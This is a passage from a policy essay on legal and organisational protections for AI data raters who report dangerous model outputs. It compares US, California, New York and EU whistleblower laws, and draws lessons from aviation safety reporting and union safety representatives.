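No federal law is written specifically for AI whistleblowers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. No contract could waive these rights. In June 2026, two senators proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, but it had not become law when Sayidali and colleagues described it in August.

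The bill would help a freelancer whom the developer pays directly, but it would protect a vendor's employee poorly because it defines the employer as whoever pays the worker. The vendor could not punish her for writing to Congress, but nothing would clearly stop the developer from having her removed. The bill also protects internal reports only when they go to someone at the worker's own employer, so she would have less protection if she warned the developer, the company best placed to fix the model, than if she wrote to Congress.

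Outside evaluators have the same problem. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that an evaluator's researchers might see a developer report only its favorable results, yet have no employment relationship with it. They recommend covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system or related safety information under a written agreement. They also recommend deleting the words about an inappropriate response, which could require whistleblowers to prove both the danger and the company's failure to deal with it. Proving that failure would be especially hard for raters, who rarely learn what the developer did with a report.

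Congress and the courts have closed similar gaps before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud against shareholders. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Department of Labor's narrow readings of the act led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered employees of a public company's private contractors. In May 2026 the Senate passed the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, which would replace the list of workers protected under defense contracts with the term "protected individual".

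The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has the clearest wording on subcontracting chains. It covers the self-employed and "any persons working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers". Since August 2, 2026, it has also covered reports of AI Act breaches. People can report directly to the authorities, and no contract can waive their rights. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger.

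The directive also protects the companies that whistleblowers work for. If a developer canceled a contract because one of the vendor's raters had gone to the authorities, the vendor could seek protection. This matters because a vendor that fears losing a client has a strong reason to keep its workers quiet.

But the directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law, so a rater would have to connect the painkiller answer to a duty the developer had failed to meet. Companies must let their own workers use their internal reporting channels but can choose whether to include contractors' staff. Each member country decides whether its authorities and companies must accept anonymous reports.

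| Law | Status | Deciding words | A vendor's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk" of critical incidents | Probably not covered |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Bound any "contractor or subcontractor of the developer" | Covered, with access to the developer's channel |
| New York's general law | In force, with no whistleblower section added by RAISE | Employees and independent contractors reporting practices "of the employer" | Covered for the vendor's practices, doubtful for the client's |
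| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Employee or independent contractor of whoever pays them | Covered against the vendor, not the developer |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force | Persons working under "contractors, subcontractors and suppliers" | Covered for breaches of EU law |

None of these laws would reliably help the woman in Nairobi. California's Labor Code applies to jobs under California law, and American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise. The EU directive might cover her in principle if she worked for a supplier to a European company, but a European court would have difficulty making a Kenyan firm rehire her.

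Another federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, could weaken some state protections. It would protect employees who report violations of federal AI laws, but it would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws most likely to be affected. The draft exempts laws of general applicability, so New York's whistleblower law, which covers contractors, should remain in force even if SB 53's narrower protections are suspended.

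### The AI companies' own channels

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an internal channel where covered employees can anonymously report catastrophic risks and violations. Under the section reproduced by FindLaw, the developer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. Developers may open the channel to vendors' workers, but the law doesn't require it.

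The published policies mostly concern employees. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, and in October 2024 it published its Raising Concerns Policy, which it presented as protecting employees' right to make disclosures. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy published that month let "staff" report breaches of the policy anonymously. In it, Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage employees, job candidates and former employees from raising safety concerns, but the promise did not cover vendors' workers.

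Microsoft's supplier code of conduct goes further by directing suppliers with concerns to Microsoft's own reporting lines, which accept anonymous reports. However, supplier codes mainly cover issues such as corruption and working conditions, so a rater might not think to use these lines to report a dangerous answer.

Workers also can't use a developer's reporting channel if they don't know who the developer is. A developer could get around this by adding a "report a danger" button to the rating tool. The button would send the model's answer and the rater's comment directly to the developer's safety staff, without naming the developer or going through the vendor. The rater would not have to copy anything confidential, and a report would take less than a minute.

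Anonymity is harder to provide. Rating platforms record who saw each answer, and some capture workers' screens. If only three people rated the painkiller answer, a vendor that learned of the report would have a one-in-three chance of guessing the sender. The developer would need to keep the original answer from the vendor, or wait and combine several similar reports before raising the problem.

### Neutral bodies, worker representatives and protection from removal

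Aviation has long had a solution to the fear of reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Dulles airport, outside Washington, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. All 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Mechanics and cabin crew can use the system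 too, including those who work for contractors.

The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will use a confidential channel but much weaker evidence about how many accidents the reports have prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about one hazard may mean that the hazard is growing or only that more people have noticed it. British railways have a similar confidential service, CIRAS, which also takes reports from contractors' staff.

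A neutral body for AI could collect reports from raters at many vendors, notice when different reports describe the same fault, and warn several developers at once. The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it controls the penalty they fear, but raters mostly fear losing work from a vendor, which a neutral body could not prevent unless the vendor or its client agreed. Confidentiality would therefore matter even more than it does in aviation.

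Worker representatives can raise a problem without revealing who noticed it. Some of the best evidence comes from American coal mines, where unions can appoint safety representatives. Alison Morantz, a legal scholar, found in *Coal Mine Safety* (2013) that unionized underground mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths than comparable non-union mines, but recorded more injuries overall. Union miners were probably safer but also more willing to report minor injuries, which would fit the under-reporting found among insecure workers. Unions do many other things, so the study can't isolate the effect of representatives.

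On North Sea oil platforms, all workers elect safety representatives, regardless of who employs them. An AI developer could set up something similar for raters by meeting with rater representatives from all its vendors, much as some plants include contract workers on joint safety committees. This would be harder to organize than on a platform because many raters work from home and never meet.

Representatives and hotlines are less useful if a host can quietly get rid of people who use them. North Sea contract workers call this "NRB", for "not required back". Labor hire miners at Grosvenor feared the same treatment. Gitau and colleagues propose that any punishment within 90 days of a report should count as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. For raters, the rule would have to cover a sudden lack of tasks, since a platform can end someone's income without dismissing them. Developers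 could put this rule in their vendor contracts now.

### Trivial reports and leaked secrets

A channel open to every rater would receive many reports that aren't useful, such as complaints about pay or a disputed score and reports of faults the developer already knew about. Suppose 10,000 raters each send two reports a year, and only 5 percent are useful. If someone spends ten minutes on each report, the sorting takes about 3,300 hours a year, or less than two full-time jobs. That is a little over three hours for each of the 1,000 useful reports. Grouping duplicates automatically would reduce that time. A company large enough to employ 10,000 raters could hire people to do this, though they might still miss an urgent report if too many arrived on the same day.

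The worry about trade secrets is more serious. Contract workers often serve several competing developers, and the Mercor breach showed how much damage leaked confidential material can do. But most of these laws protect only reports made to the authorities or inside a company, so they would not protect a worker who sold a training method to a rival, even if she called herself a whistleblower. A reporting button inside the rating tool creates even less risk, because the information stays on the developer's systems. Without a safe way to report, a worried rater may stay silent or go to a journalist, and the developer has less control over what a journalist publishes.
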